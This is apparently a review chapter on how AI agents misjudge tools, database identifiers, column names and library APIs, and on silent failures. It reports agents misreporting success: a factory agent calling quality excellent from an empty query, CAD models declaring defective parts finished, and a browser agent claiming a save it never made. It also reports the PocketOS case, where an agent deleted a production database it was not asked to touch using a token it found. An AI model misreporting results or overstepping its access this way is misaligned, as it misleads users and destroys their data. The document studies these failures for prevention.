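*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) also found that wrong values were the most common fault in the arguments of tool calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read the specifications of seven MCP servers and wrote realistic tasks, along with the calls that would solve them. Two other models graded the calls. Both graders found wrong values four to five times as often as any other kind of argument fault. Tools with more parameters also tended to get lower scores. But nobody ran the calls, so the graders could judge only whether a value looked right.

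### The bonding station

An identifier is particularly hard to guess because an organisation can choose any code it likes. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. When a user asked about quality problems at the bonding station, where workers glue parts together, the model wrote a database query for a station called `BOND-1`. The factory numbered its stations from S1 to S6, and bonding was S4.

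The query returned no rows, and the model treated this as evidence that there were no problems. It reported that quality at the bonding station was excellent, although that station had the highest rate of quality reports on the line that week. A query about a perfect station would also have returned no rows, so the empty result did not show that the model's guess was wrong.

To measure how often this happens, Chethan put 72 questions to Qwen3-32B, one for each of 12 tools in each of six simulated businesses. When the schema defined identifiers such as `station_id` only as text, the model invented identifiers for 31 of the questions (43%), including `TABLET-PRESS-1` in a drug factory and `PICK-ZONE-A` in a warehouse. When the schema listed the permitted values, the model invented none and answered all 72 questions correctly.

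The paper is inconsistent about the other questions. According to its text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers led to empty results, but its table lists 27 empty results in addition to the 31. Only 14 of the 72 calls worked if the table is right, while the text's version would leave 27 calls with no reported outcome.

The comparison is also rather one-sided. Nobody could work out from the words "bonding station" that the code is S4, so the only good options for the model without the list were to look it up or ask. Chethan proposes an elaborate "ontology" that links each station to its failure codes, certifications and regulations, but concedes that an ordinary list of permitted values would probably prevent most of the invented identifiers. The system can also check an identifier before running the query. If the model writes `BOND-1`, it gets an error with the list of real stations and can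 try again with `S4`.

### Cryptic column names

The same problem arises with databases, whose column names may be unclear. In text-to-SQL, a model translates a question in ordinary language into SQL, the standard database query language, so it has to decide which columns hold the answer.

In *SNAILS*, Luoma and Kumar (2025) tested how much the names matter by using 503 questions about nine real databases, which covered subjects such as park wildlife, car crashes and business accounts. They wrote each column name in three ways. A regular name uses full words, such as `vegetation_height`. A low-naturalness name, such as `VegHeight`, uses abbreviations most people could work out. A least-natural name, such as `VgHt`, makes sense only to people who already know the data. The data stayed the same, and the researchers translated the names back before running each query.

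They measured how many of the tables and columns needed for an answer appeared in the model's query:

recall = |needed names ∩ names in the query| / |needed names|

A query with four of the five needed names has a recall of 0.8. For every model, recall was about 20% lower with the least natural names than with either of the clearer versions. The difference between full words and ordinary abbreviations was much smaller. The strongest models in the test, Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o, were the least sensitive to names, and later models may be even less sensitive.

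The models occasionally changed names they had been shown. They tended to write `employee` for a table called `table_employee`, and to replace spaces in a name with underscores. The agents that kept writing `click` after the shop had renamed it `press` did something similar.

Many real databases contain names like `VgHt`. Luoma and Kumar used an automatic classifier to examine over 22,000 real database designs, and in 32% of them at least a tenth of the names were of the least natural kind. In the test databases of *Finding the Right Tables and Columns* (2026), 71% of the columns needed for the answers had abbreviations or codes for names, such as `mtbfh`, which probably means "mean time between failures in hours". By contrast, *SQLMorph* (2026) found that about 80% of the names in BIRD, a popular text-to-SQL benchmark, are natural. High scores on BIRD may therefore overstate how well a model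 would do with a company's own database.

Some cryptic names are widely documented. *Automatic Prompt Engineering with No Task Cues and No Tuning* (2026) includes the example `gbstk`, which stands for the overall status of a sales document in SAP's business software. A model may well have memorised this from manuals and forums, but the same company's home-made name `mtbfh` will not be in any manual.

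### Guessing the name from the meaning

A model may also have to guess in the other direction, when it knows what data it wants but not what the column is called. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, studied an agent that sees a database through a list of business terms. Normally, a translation tool shows it which column belongs to each term. In one condition, they removed this tool, forbade the agent to inspect the database's catalogue, and told it to infer the column names from the terms. In another, they gave it a simple lookup tool that returned the real names.

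They ran 135 tasks with the original column names, which closely follow the business terms, and then replaced all the names of tables and columns with codes such as `c_06e4c`. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Column names | Guessing | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | original | 76.8 | 88.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | codes | 22.2 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | original | 51.6 | 64.2 |
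| Qwen3.5-27B | codes | 14.8 | 60.7 |

When the names were conventional, Gemini guessed well enough to complete over three-quarters of the tasks, though it may also have remembered some of the databases, which are public. When codes replaced the names, it succeeded only where sample queries in the documentation happened to contain the codes. It failed all 24 tasks that had no such clue. With the lookup tool, the codes had almost no effect on its success.

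The researchers also tested outdated documentation by changing the column names but leaving the old ones in 213 of the 2,312 descriptions. Guessing then failed on every task. Even with the translation tool, which supplied the correct names, Gemini scored 69.1%, compared with 80.0% on the original database. About half of this loss came from queries that used the old names from the descriptions.

Where a lookup isn't possible, a company can give its columns better names without changing the original data by using an SQL "view", a kind of second table that shows the same data under different names. Luoma and Kumar recommend views with full-word names for databases that are hard to rename. *EGREFINE* (2026) has a language model propose new names and keeps those that lead to more correct queries, with larger gains for weaker models. PA-Tool does something similar for tools.

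### What a column contains

A name that seems clear can still be ambiguous. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for agents that prepare company data, gives the example of a column described as "total amount", which could mean the total before tax, after tax, or with shipping included. The benchmark's answer key assumed one of these meanings, though the description didn't specify which. The auditors count this as a fault of the benchmark because an agent had no way to know. In a company's accounts, the same ambiguity would produce a wrong figure, regardless of who was at fault.

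Empty cells cause similar trouble. If the column `left_on` is empty for Maria Silva, she may still work there, or nobody may have entered her leaving date. Data types don't help much, because a type such as TEXT gives little information about the format or meaning of the values (*DexterSQL*, 2026).

*Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) found such errors when agents tried to reuse data from neuroscience experiments. One of its error categories covers agents that made wrong assumptions about what the data meant without checking the raw data, its documentation or the original analysis code. The paper recommends publishing working code with every dataset, so that agents can see how the original scientists used each field instead of relying on its name.

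However, data agents fail more often because of bad plans or mistakes in execution than because of misunderstood fields. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) sorted runs with wrong answers by cause. In only 11%, the agent used the wrong data, for instance by looking for a book's language in the `description` column when it was in `details`. In 31%, the plan was wrong, and in 57%, the agent had the right plan and data but carried out the plan incorrectly. The 11% figure reflects which column an agent chose, so it would not include an agent that picked the right column but misread its contents.

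### Buttons and screens

Some agents operate ordinary programs through the screen, as a person would. The model sees a screenshot or a numbered list of buttons and other elements, and writes a call such as `tap(12)`. It has to guess what the element does from its label, icon or position.

*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 335 confirmed failures in 40 open-source applications of this kind, sorted into 11 patterns. A few of its examples are model errors. One phone agent wrote `tap(70)` when the screen had only 66 elements. A Windows agent called `functions.click_tool`, which the application had never registered. OpenAI's format for tools uses the prefix `functions.`, so the model may have learned to add it in training. A browser agent said it had saved a file when it had not written one.

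In many of the other failures, the model acted sensibly on what it was given and the application caused the error, though the result looks like a bad guess. One agent asked to scroll by 200 pixels, but the application changed this to 500 and overshot the target. Another typed a WhatsApp message and correctly clicked where the send button appeared, but the application's own transparent status window covered the button and caught the click. A third application always gave its model a screen size of 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever the real size.

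Shao and colleagues classify even `tap(70)` as a defect of the application, because a simple check would have stopped it. They studied missing checks of this sort and didn't count how many of the 335 failures began with a model's mistake, so their study doesn't show how often models misjudge what a button does.

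## Guessed library behaviour in generated code

Most programs that a model writes depend on libraries, collections of ready-made functions. When a model calls a tool, the prompt at least contains the tool's schema. A library usually appears in the prompt only as a line such as `import numpy as np`, which loads a popular Python library for numerical work but doesn't describe any of its hundreds of functions. The model has to remember what they do or infer it from their names. Memory works well for NumPy, which appears often in the training data. For a company's private library, or a public one that changed last month, the model may have little more than names to go on unless it reads the documentation or source code.

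### Filling in hidden calls

*Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He et al., 2025) tested models on 3,000 different API calls in Python and 3,000 in Java, taken from real code on GitHub. An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions and parameters that a library offers to other programs. In the first task, the model was given a call's arguments and had to fill in the name of the method (a function that belongs to an object or class). In the second, it was given the name and had to write the arguments.

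The three models were StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the 2024 version of GitHub Copilot, all of which suggest code while a programmer types. They reproduced the original method name in 64% to 85% of the Python cases and 44% to 61% of the Java cases. But a different answer can also be right, so two of the researchers examined mismatches by hand. They labelled 3,209 misuses of methods and 3,492 of parameters, and sorted them into four types:

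- Intent misuse: the model picks a real method that doesn't do what the program needs.
- Hallucination: the method or parameter doesn't exist, such as `setCubic` in a Java class of mathematical helpers.
- Missing item: the model leaves out something the call requires, such as the second of two arguments.
- Redundancy: the model adds something useless, such as a call to `initialize()` after `loadNow()`, which has already done the initialising.

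These are the percentages of mismatches of each type:

| Model | Task | Intent | Hallucination | Missing | Redundancy | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | Python methods | 30.4 | 40.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 20.4 |
| StarCoder | Python parameters | 7.4 | 31.3 | 26.5 | 14.8 | 20.0 |
| StarCoder | Java methods | 27.0 | 34.6 | 11.3 | 10.2 | 16.9 |
| StarCoder | Java parameters | 5.5 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 8.2 | 28.0 |
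| Copilot | Python methods | 25.0 | 33.0 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 27.3 |
| Copilot | Python parameters | 6.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 | 12.0 | 28.0 |
| Copilot | Java methods | 22.0 | 29.0 | 12.5 | 12.0 | 24.5 |
| Copilot | Java parameters | 4.0 | 39.0 | 15.0 | 7.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Python methods | 23.6 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 6.4 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Python parameters | 6.5 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 10.7 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Java methods | 20.5 | 26.8 | 11.7 | 10.5 | 30.5 |
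| Qwen2.5-Coder | Java parameters | 4.2 | 33.5 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 43.0 |

The rates per call are much lower. Qwen2.5-Coder missed the original name in 14.6% of the Python cases, and 23.6% of those misses were intent misuse, so intent misuse accounted for about 3.4% of all its Python method names. The same calculation gives 15% for StarCoder in Java, the worst case.

All three models are now old. Zhuo and colleagues cite an even older result, now only of historical interest, in which GPT-4 misused an API in 62% of its answers to questions about 18 Java APIs.

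### A real method for the wrong job

Intent misuse comes closest to a confabulated affordance, because the method exists but the model uses it as if it did something else. In the paper's example, a function called `farthest()` has to find the point farthest from a reference point, so it needs the length, or magnitude, of the vector to each point. The original code used a function called `magnitude`, but the model used `np.abs`, NumPy's absolute-value function, which only removes the minus signs from a list of numbers.

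For a single number, the absolute value and the magnitude are the same, and mathematicians write both with vertical bars. For a vector they differ. The magnitude of (3, −4) is √(3² + 4²) = 5, but `np.abs` returns (3, 4). If a program then uses the largest number in each result to find the point farthest from the origin, it will choose (4, 0) over (3, 3) because 4 is more than 3. But (3, 3) is farther away, at a distance of 4.24. The program doesn't crash, and it gives the right answer for points along a single axis.

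Errors of this kind still turn up in ordinary software work. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, searched GitHub for changes that attributed a fault to an AI tool, read ChatGPT conversations in which the model had apologised for a mistake, and interviewed 20 people who use coding tools. They found 36 cases in which the model had chosen an existing but unsuitable API, 32 with wrong parameters, and nearly 70 with a function or attribute that didn't exist. The counts include only faults that somebody noticed and reported, so they don't show how common each kind is. Unsuitable API choices are probably underrepresented because they are the hardest to notice.

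In one case, Copilot called `selectRelevantChunks()` where the program needed `selectChunks()`. The developer first suspected a wrong data type, then realised that it was the wrong function. In another, ChatGPT wrote `keyboard.is_pressed(20)` to detect the Caps Lock key, but the program responded to the letter T. Windows has two numbering systems for keys, and 20 means Caps Lock in one and T in the other. Tufano and colleagues suggest that such errors may come from mixing up the conventions of similar libraries.

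### Which wrong guesses get caught

A compiler translates a program into a form that the computer can run, and in languages such as Java and Rust it first checks that every call fits the library's definitions. Python has no such step by default, though separate type checkers can do some of the same work. A test runs the program and compares the result with the right answer. These checks catch different guesses:

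| Wrong guess | First check that should catch it |
|---|---|
| The method doesn't exist, or a required argument is missing | The compiler in Java or Rust; in Python, a type checker or running that line |
| A text option has a value that the library doesn't accept | Usually running that line |
| A real method does a different job but takes and returns the same types | A test of the result |
| A valid value has a different meaning, such as key 20 | A test of the result |
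| The method behaves as expected only on ordinary data | A test with unusual data |

The last row includes many errors in data analysis. *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries* (Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi, 2025) gives an example with `SimpleImputer`, from the Python library scikit-learn. It normally fills gaps in a table, as its name suggests. But when asked to fill gaps with a column's mean, it drops any completely empty column, which has no mean, as the documentation explains. The program then tried to read the second column of a table that now had only one, and crashed. If the table had started with three columns, the same line would have returned the third column's numbers as if they belonged to the second.

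Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, provide figures for more recent models. They asked for small Rust programs that needed a recently changed library function. In one condition, the model wrote the program without any feedback. In another, it received the compiler's error messages and could try again up to 15 times. In a third, it also received errors while it was still writing. For this, the researchers' software completes the unfinished program with placeholders, so that the ordinary compiler can check it. The middle column of results below is what remains after subtracting the other two from 100%:

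| Model | Feedback | Does not compile | Compiles but fails tests | Passes tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 51.7 | 5.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | After writing | 6.7 | 8.3 | 85.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | During and after | 0.0 | 13.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | None | 65.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | After writing | 13.3 | 11.7 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | During and after | 3.3 | 16.7 | 80.0 |
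| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None | 68.3 | 5.0 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | After writing | 16.7 | 5.0 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | During and after | 13.3 | 6.7 | 80.0 |

Compiler messages roughly doubled or tripled the share of working programs. But after Opus had fixed all its compiler errors, 13.3% of its programs still did the wrong thing. Some of these may contain a wrong guess about the changed function, and others may be unrelated to the library. Judging by the percentages, each row covers 60 programs, so 13.3% is only eight.

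### Libraries that have changed

When a library changes quickly, models often write code that uses the old locations of its components. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 files that models had written with frameworks such as LangChain and AutoGen, which developers use to build AI applications. In 84 files, at least one import (a line that loads part of a library) was wrong, missing or unused. The most common error, accounting for 93 of 228, was importing a real component from the wrong place. GPT-5.2, for example, imported LangChain's PDF reader from `langchain.document_loaders` after it had moved to `langchain_community.document_loaders`. An error like this stops the program when it reaches the import, so the developer will know about it.

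A coding agent can avoid many of these errors by reading the library's files first, but doesn't always do so. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents established libraries along with problems to solve. When the prompt only told GPT-5.6 Luna to use the library and write little code, it never opened the library in 24% of attempts. It also never saw 36% of the library's functions and other named parts that an expert's solution used. Telling it to read the documentation reduced this to 5%.

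Luna searched the files for names it expected to find, so it missed features that had other names or that it didn't remember. A model with only a list of tool names can overlook the right tool in much the same way. This did little harm to correctness here, because Luna could write the features it missed itself, though its programs were longer as a result. It passed 85.9% of the tests with the brief prompt and 84.5% with the detailed one.

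More reasoning made a bigger difference to correctness. At the low setting, Luna read two library files on average and passed 51.4% of the tests, while at the high setting it read 15 and passed 84.5%. Reading more probably helped, but a model that reasons longer also plans and checks more, and the experiment didn't separate these effects.

### What documentation adds

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested the effect of documentation on its own. They collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and asked 11 models whose training data ended before then to write a short program using each changed function. When the models were given a brief description of the change, about a third of the programs used the new version and ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share to nearly three-fifths. Asking the models to reason first and then check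 their work against the documentation helped further.

Ashik and colleagues tested only whether a program ran, so one that used the function and printed a wrong answer counted as correct. But they did find mistakes about behaviour among the programs that used the new version and still crashed, even with all this help. Of these, 26.6% had wrong parameters, and another 16% were based on a false assumption about what the function did, for instance that its result had a method it lacked.

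One failure looks very much like the effect of a familiar name. The prompt contained the documentation for `unique_values`, a function introduced in NumPy 2.0, and asked for a program that used it. GPT-4o mini instead called the older function `unique` and stored the result in a variable named `unique_values`.

In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the exact specification of every function a task required, so failures could not come from a faulty search. The libraries were public but recent enough to be unfamiliar to the models. On tasks with one of them, numba-cuda, DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.0% at the first attempt, compared with 30.0% without the specifications. Llama 3.1 8B went from 8.1% to 13.1%. Training models on automatically generated examples of the library in use helped more, with gains of 14 to 32 percentage points over models that had neither the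 training nor the specifications. *Learning from Execution* (2026) proposes a method that requires no retraining, where the model turns the results of earlier attempts into guidelines for using the library.

Majdoub and colleagues built a system that works out which libraries a program needs, retrieves their current documentation, writes the code, and corrects it when the imports or dependencies fail. This reduced library errors by 38% to 55% across five models, including GPT-5. A coding agent with internet access and permission to run code can do much the same by itself, so a separate system may help less now.

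### Repairing calls afterwards

Another approach is to let the model guess and have a second model look for mistakes. Zhuo and colleagues built a repair method called Dr.Fix, which takes a model through four steps:

1. Look for a misuse, or answer that there is none.
2. Classify it as one of the four types.
3. Explain why the call is wrong.
4. Propose a correction.

Dr.Fix was tested on 524 of the misuses by StarCoder and Copilot. GPT-4o restored the original call in 120 cases (23%) when asked only to find and fix any misuse, and in 293 (56%) when using Dr.Fix. Without the definitions and examples of the four misuse types, Dr.Fix still restored 276, so most of the gain came from working in steps.

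The researchers also included 100 correct snippets. With the simple prompt, GPT-4o left only 3% of them alone. Dr.Fix raised this to 84%, a large improvement, but that may still be too low for everyday use. If 5 of every 100 calls in a program are wrong, Dr.Fix would raise about 15 false alarms at this rate (16% of the 95 correct calls) and find at most 5 real mistakes.

Dr.Fix works without documentation, so its corrections are limited to what the second model learned in training. Galappaththi and colleagues gave their checker a description of the data and the relevant rule from the documentation, if there was one. The best model fixed 51% of the misuses in their collection. In a more realistic version, where the model had to choose what to look up, it fixed 39%.

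### Whether the name is to blame

Most of these studies count misuse without showing that a name caused it. The model may have written `np.abs` because it treated "absolute value" as meaning "length", or because the function is extremely common and models that predict code tend to write common things. It may also have misinterpreted the purpose of `farthest()`. All three of Zhuo and colleagues' models missed the same 721 of the 3,000 Java method names. Shared naming conventions could explain this, or the original code could have been impossible to predict.

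A few cases suggest more clearly that models guess from names. DeepSeek-Coder, one of the models in the study by Zhang and colleagues, called `ndonnx.where` with one argument, although the specification in the prompt listed three. NumPy's `where` function accepts a single argument, so the model may have assumed that `ndonnx.where` works the same way. The researchers attribute the error to a misreading of the specification, and single cases aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

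An experiment could settle it by changing the names and nothing else. It would need a new library, so that no model could remember it, with pairs of functions that take the same arguments and return the same type of result. For example, one function might hide a user's account and keep the data, and the other might delete the data after ninety days. The researchers would prepare three versions:

| Version | Function that keeps the data | Function that deletes it |
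|---|---|---|
| Accurate | `archive_user` | `purge_user` |
| Swapped | `purge_user` | `archive_user` |
| Neutral | `function_1` | `function_2` |

Each model would then write programs for the same tasks with each version, such as taking Maria Silva off the active list in a way that allows her to return. The compiler would accept either function, and a test would record which one ran. The influence of the name is the difference between two probabilities:

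*P*(keeps the data | accurate names) − *P*(keeps the data | swapped names)

A result near 1 would mean that the model chose almost entirely by name, and a result near 0 would mean that the name made no difference. Half of the runs should include documentation, because a model that follows a swapped name without it is making a reasonable inference from the only evidence it has. If the model made the same choice when the documentation plainly stated what the function does, that would show that it gave more weight to the name than to the documentation.

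The renaming experiments by Le and colleagues come close to this design, but their models could read the code behind the names.

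## Wrong guesses that produce no error

A *silent failure* is a call that runs without an error but does something other than what the model intended. A programmer who suspects that `farthest()` is wrong can check it by working out which point is farthest, but an agent that archives Maria Silva's account usually has only the server's response to go on. If that response contains no error, the agent carries on and tells the user that the job is done.

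### How a wrong call gets through

The application first checks the call against the schema, which covers only its form. If the model swaps two digits and writes `u_4812` instead of `u_4821`, the call passes and removes one of Maria's colleagues from the active list. Even a stricter schema that required `u_` followed by four digits would accept `u_4812`.

Many servers also ignore parameters they don't recognise, so that old servers can handle requests from newer software. JSON Schema, the format in which MCP tools define their parameters, allows extra ones unless the developer sets `additionalProperties` to false. If a model adds the made-up `notify=false` to its call, a lenient server drops the parameter, archives Maria's account and returns "ok". Maria receives an automatic email, but the model tells the office manager that none was sent.

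An empty result can be just as misleading, as it was for the factory agent that queried a bonding station that didn't exist. If a model calls `list_invoices(owner="Maria Silva")` to find Maria's unpaid invoices, but the system files hers under the ID `u_4821`, the model gets an empty list and may conclude that she owes nothing.

Finally, the model assumes its guess was right when it interprets the response. A tool that keeps Maria's data and a tool that deletes it after ninety days would both return `{"status": "ok"}`, so the response doesn't make either more likely. A model that then reports "archived, and easy to restore" is treating the successful call as evidence for its guess about what the tool does. Checking the list of active users wouldn't help, because Maria would be missing from it in both cases.

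### Small errors over many calls

Suppose a task takes ten calls, each depending on the ones before, and the model gets each call right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.599

So a model that is wrong once in twenty calls fails about two tasks in five.

Errors from guessing are often not independent. A model that misinterprets `hard` and has to archive ten people will probably make the same mistake ten times. If one guess decides all ten calls, the chance that all are right stays at 95%, but a wrong guess affects all ten accounts. At the other extreme, no run ever contains more than one error, and the chance falls to 50% because each call adds a separate 5% chance of an error. The 60% figure lies between these extremes, and in every case an average of one call in twenty is wrong.

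Error messages change this calculation. Let *c* be the share of wrong calls that produce an error which the model then corrects. With independent errors, the chance of ten correct steps becomes:

(1 − 0.05 × (1 − *c*))¹⁰

If *c* is 0.8, this is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. The model guesses no better than before, but four out of five wrong guesses are now detected in time. A developer may be able to get this benefit by improving the server, even without improving the model.

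### An audit of scientific tools

ToolUniverse is a platform that gives AI agents access to scientific databases and software. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) uses it to look for calls that appear to succeed but return incomplete, altered or ambiguous information without the user being told. This category is slightly broader than wrong guesses, because the fault may lie entirely in the tool.

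A call in ToolUniverse passes through several layers, and information can be lost at each one. The agent calls a wrapper, a small program that forwards the request to a database's API and tidies up the response. The researchers sampled 63 scientific resources and had a coding agent read the documentation, release notes and bug reports for each, looking for places where the layers might not match. The coding agent then wrote a request to test each suspected fault without mentioning it. A second agent, running on the small model Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, carried out the requests. If a fault appeared, the second agent ran four more requests for the same fault; if not, it ran two more. Two of the researchers then checked 198 test cases from 15 of the resources by hand and confirmed 91 failures.

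They sorted the failures by where they began:

| Origin | Example |
|---|---|
| The resource itself | A search in ChIP-Atlas, a database on gene regulation, returns near matches and can't distinguish a molecule from a modified form of it |
| Function missing from the API | The website of KEGG, a database of genes and pathways, has mapping tools that its API lacks |
| Function only partly in the API | The API of BiGG Models leaves the organism blank for one model, although the website shows it |
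| Function missing from the wrapper | The API of AMPSphere, a collection of antimicrobial peptides, supplies overall statistics, but no ToolUniverse tool requests them |
| Function only partly in the wrapper | The wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, drops the field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification |
| Output that the agent can't use | None confirmed |
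| Output that the agent misreads | The agent takes a ChIP-Atlas score for a general measure of confidence |

The API accounted for 52 of the 91 failures and the wrapper for 25. Another 11 came from the resource itself or the agent's reading of the output, and the researchers couldn't attribute the other three. Missing data or fields were the most common kind of fault (38 cases), followed by problems with searching, filtering or ranking (20).

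In the ChIP-Atlas example, the agent guessed what a data field meant. The field is a score equal to −10 × log₁₀(*Q*), where *Q* is roughly the share of false positives to expect among results at least that strong. A score of 20 means *Q* is 1 in 100, and 40 means 1 in 10,000. Someone who reads the score as ordinary confidence might think 40 is twice as good as 20, or that both are low scores out of 100. The documentation gives the formula, but the agent didn't apply it.

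Misreadings like this were rare. More often, the agent received part of the information and treated it as the whole. Singh and colleagues give the example of an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records and an agent that then reports on "the records". Their impression, for which they give no count, was that their agent generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused log-in, but often didn't mention that results might be cut short.

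The researchers tested only where they already suspected a fault, so, as they emphasise, the 91 failures in 198 tests don't amount to a 46% failure rate for scientific tools. Their sorting of the failures is also uncertain in places. For example, they count one missing KEGG function as the wrapper's fault but state that the API lacks it too. Still, most of the confirmed failures began before the agent had anything to interpret, so a better model would not have prevented them, though it might have warned the user.

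### Measuring before claiming success

In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) studied silent failures in computer-aided design, where a program can measure exactly what an agent has made. They wrote 13 tasks, such as designing a flange with a ring of bolt holes, and 122 automatic checks on the finished parts. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7 Max) wrote code to build each part. Each model tried each task three times, for 156 attempts per condition. A silent failure was a valid part that the model declared finished but that failed at least one check.

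In the simplest condition, the model wrote its code once and never saw the result. In the second, the software ran the code and returned the part's measurements, and the model could revise its work. It could not finish until it had seen the measurements of its final version. The measurements didn't include the required dimensions or a verdict, so the model had to compare them with the request. The third condition supplied the same measurements but let the model finish without seeing those of its final version, so it could change its code and declare success in the same message. In the fourth, three copies of the model worked as planner, coder and checker.

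| Condition | Silent failures | Correct parts | Claims of success that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no measurements | 22 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| Measurements, no rule | 14 | 64.1% | 67.6% |
| Measurements, with the rule | 5 | 77.6% | 96.0% |
| Planner, coder and checker | 4 | 61.5% | 95.5% |

The fall from 22 to 5 combines the effects of seeing measurements, having several tries and following the rule. The third condition, which provided measurements without the rule, helps separate these effects. It produced no more correct parts than a single blind answer. Adding the rule reduced silent failures from 14 to 5, a borderline result that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.056), but its effect on the truth of the models' claims is far too large to be chance. Two of the four models were tested without the rule three months after they were tested with it, which makes the comparison slightly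 less reliable.

With no measurements, the models reported success in 153 of 156 attempts, and 55 of those reports were false. In 33 of the 55, the code had not produced a valid part, which an engineer would notice on opening the file. The other 22 are more serious because the part looks fine but has a defect, such as a hole that stops halfway through the plate.

The checker matched the rule on honesty but made the system too cautious. It approved only 89 of the 156 attempts and held back 11 correct parts. Models have also done poorly elsewhere at judging another agent's claims. Rodrigues and colleagues cite work by Advani on simulated customer service, where no model scored above 0.65 at telling real successes from false ones. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1.

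Thirteen of the 31 failures in the three main conditions (those in the table other than "no rule") are debatable, because they came from an L-shaped bracket whose written specification has two reasonable readings. Excluding the bracket, silent failures still fell from 16 to 2 of 144. The researchers also halved every tolerance and no verdict changed, so the faulty parts were wrong by much more than a fraction of a millimetre.

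A model may see the evidence and still not act on it. DeepSeek V3.2 had to make a bushing, a kind of sleeve, with a hole running its full 30 millimetres. The measurements showed a hole only 15 millimetres deep. In its final message, the model said the hole was half the required length but declared the part done.

These models weren't guessing what a tool did from its name, so the study doesn't measure confabulated affordances. But the remedy applies to wrong guesses too. If an agent had to look up Maria's account after archiving it and before reporting success, it could see a deletion date, provided the system displays one.

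### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database, the live one its customers depended on. Jer Crane, the company's founder, posted the fullest account of the damage, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day, before anyone had recovered the data.

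The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a problem with a log-in credential. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched the files, found an access token (a key that lets a program use an online service) and sent one command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data:

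`volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`

The volume, a storage disk, held the production database. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Railway's server didn't ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The backups seemed to be gone too, so PocketOS restored a copy that was three months old. Its customers had no record of the people arriving to collect cars.

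Railway later recovered all the data. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the company did so within 30 minutes of making contact with Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. It also contradicts Crane's statement that every Railway token gives full access. Narrower tokens existed, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

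When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only" and had not checked. This is weak evidence of what the agent assumed when it made the call, although many people read it as a confession. The model wrote it afterwards, from a prompt that contained the deletion, the agent's rules and a question about what had gone wrong. It would probably have written something just as plausible whatever had led to the call.

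The facts that don't depend on this explanation are that the agent was working in staging, the volume held production data, and the command gave the volume's code but no environment. These facts are consistent with several causes. The agent may have believed that the call would leave production alone, which would be a confabulated affordance. It may have copied the wrong code, as a person might, or it may never have considered which environment the volume belonged to. Neither Crane nor Railway has published what the agent wrote and looked up before it sent the command, so the cause is still unknown.

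To narrow down the cause, someone with the full transcript could add a line stating that the volume serves production, rerun the model from that point many times, and see whether it still deletes the volume. If it almost never did, a false belief would be the likely cause. In September 2026, Anthropic used this method on a security incident and found that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after edits made it clearer that the situation was not a simulation.

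Railway's documentation would have answered only part of the question. *Manage Volumes with the Public API* warns that the delete command permanently removes the volume and all its data. The same page describes a "volume instance" as a volume in a specific environment, which suggests that a volume can exist in more than one. A careful reader might infer that deleting a volume affects every environment it exists in, but the page doesn't say so explicitly.

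The command also behaved differently from the website button of the same name. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, while the API deleted volumes at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a customer had used the same command to remove one of two conflicting volumes and picked the one with the production data. In the support thread, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions on the website. A person or model that knew the website had good reason to expect the same window from the API.

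### Interfaces that expose a wrong guess

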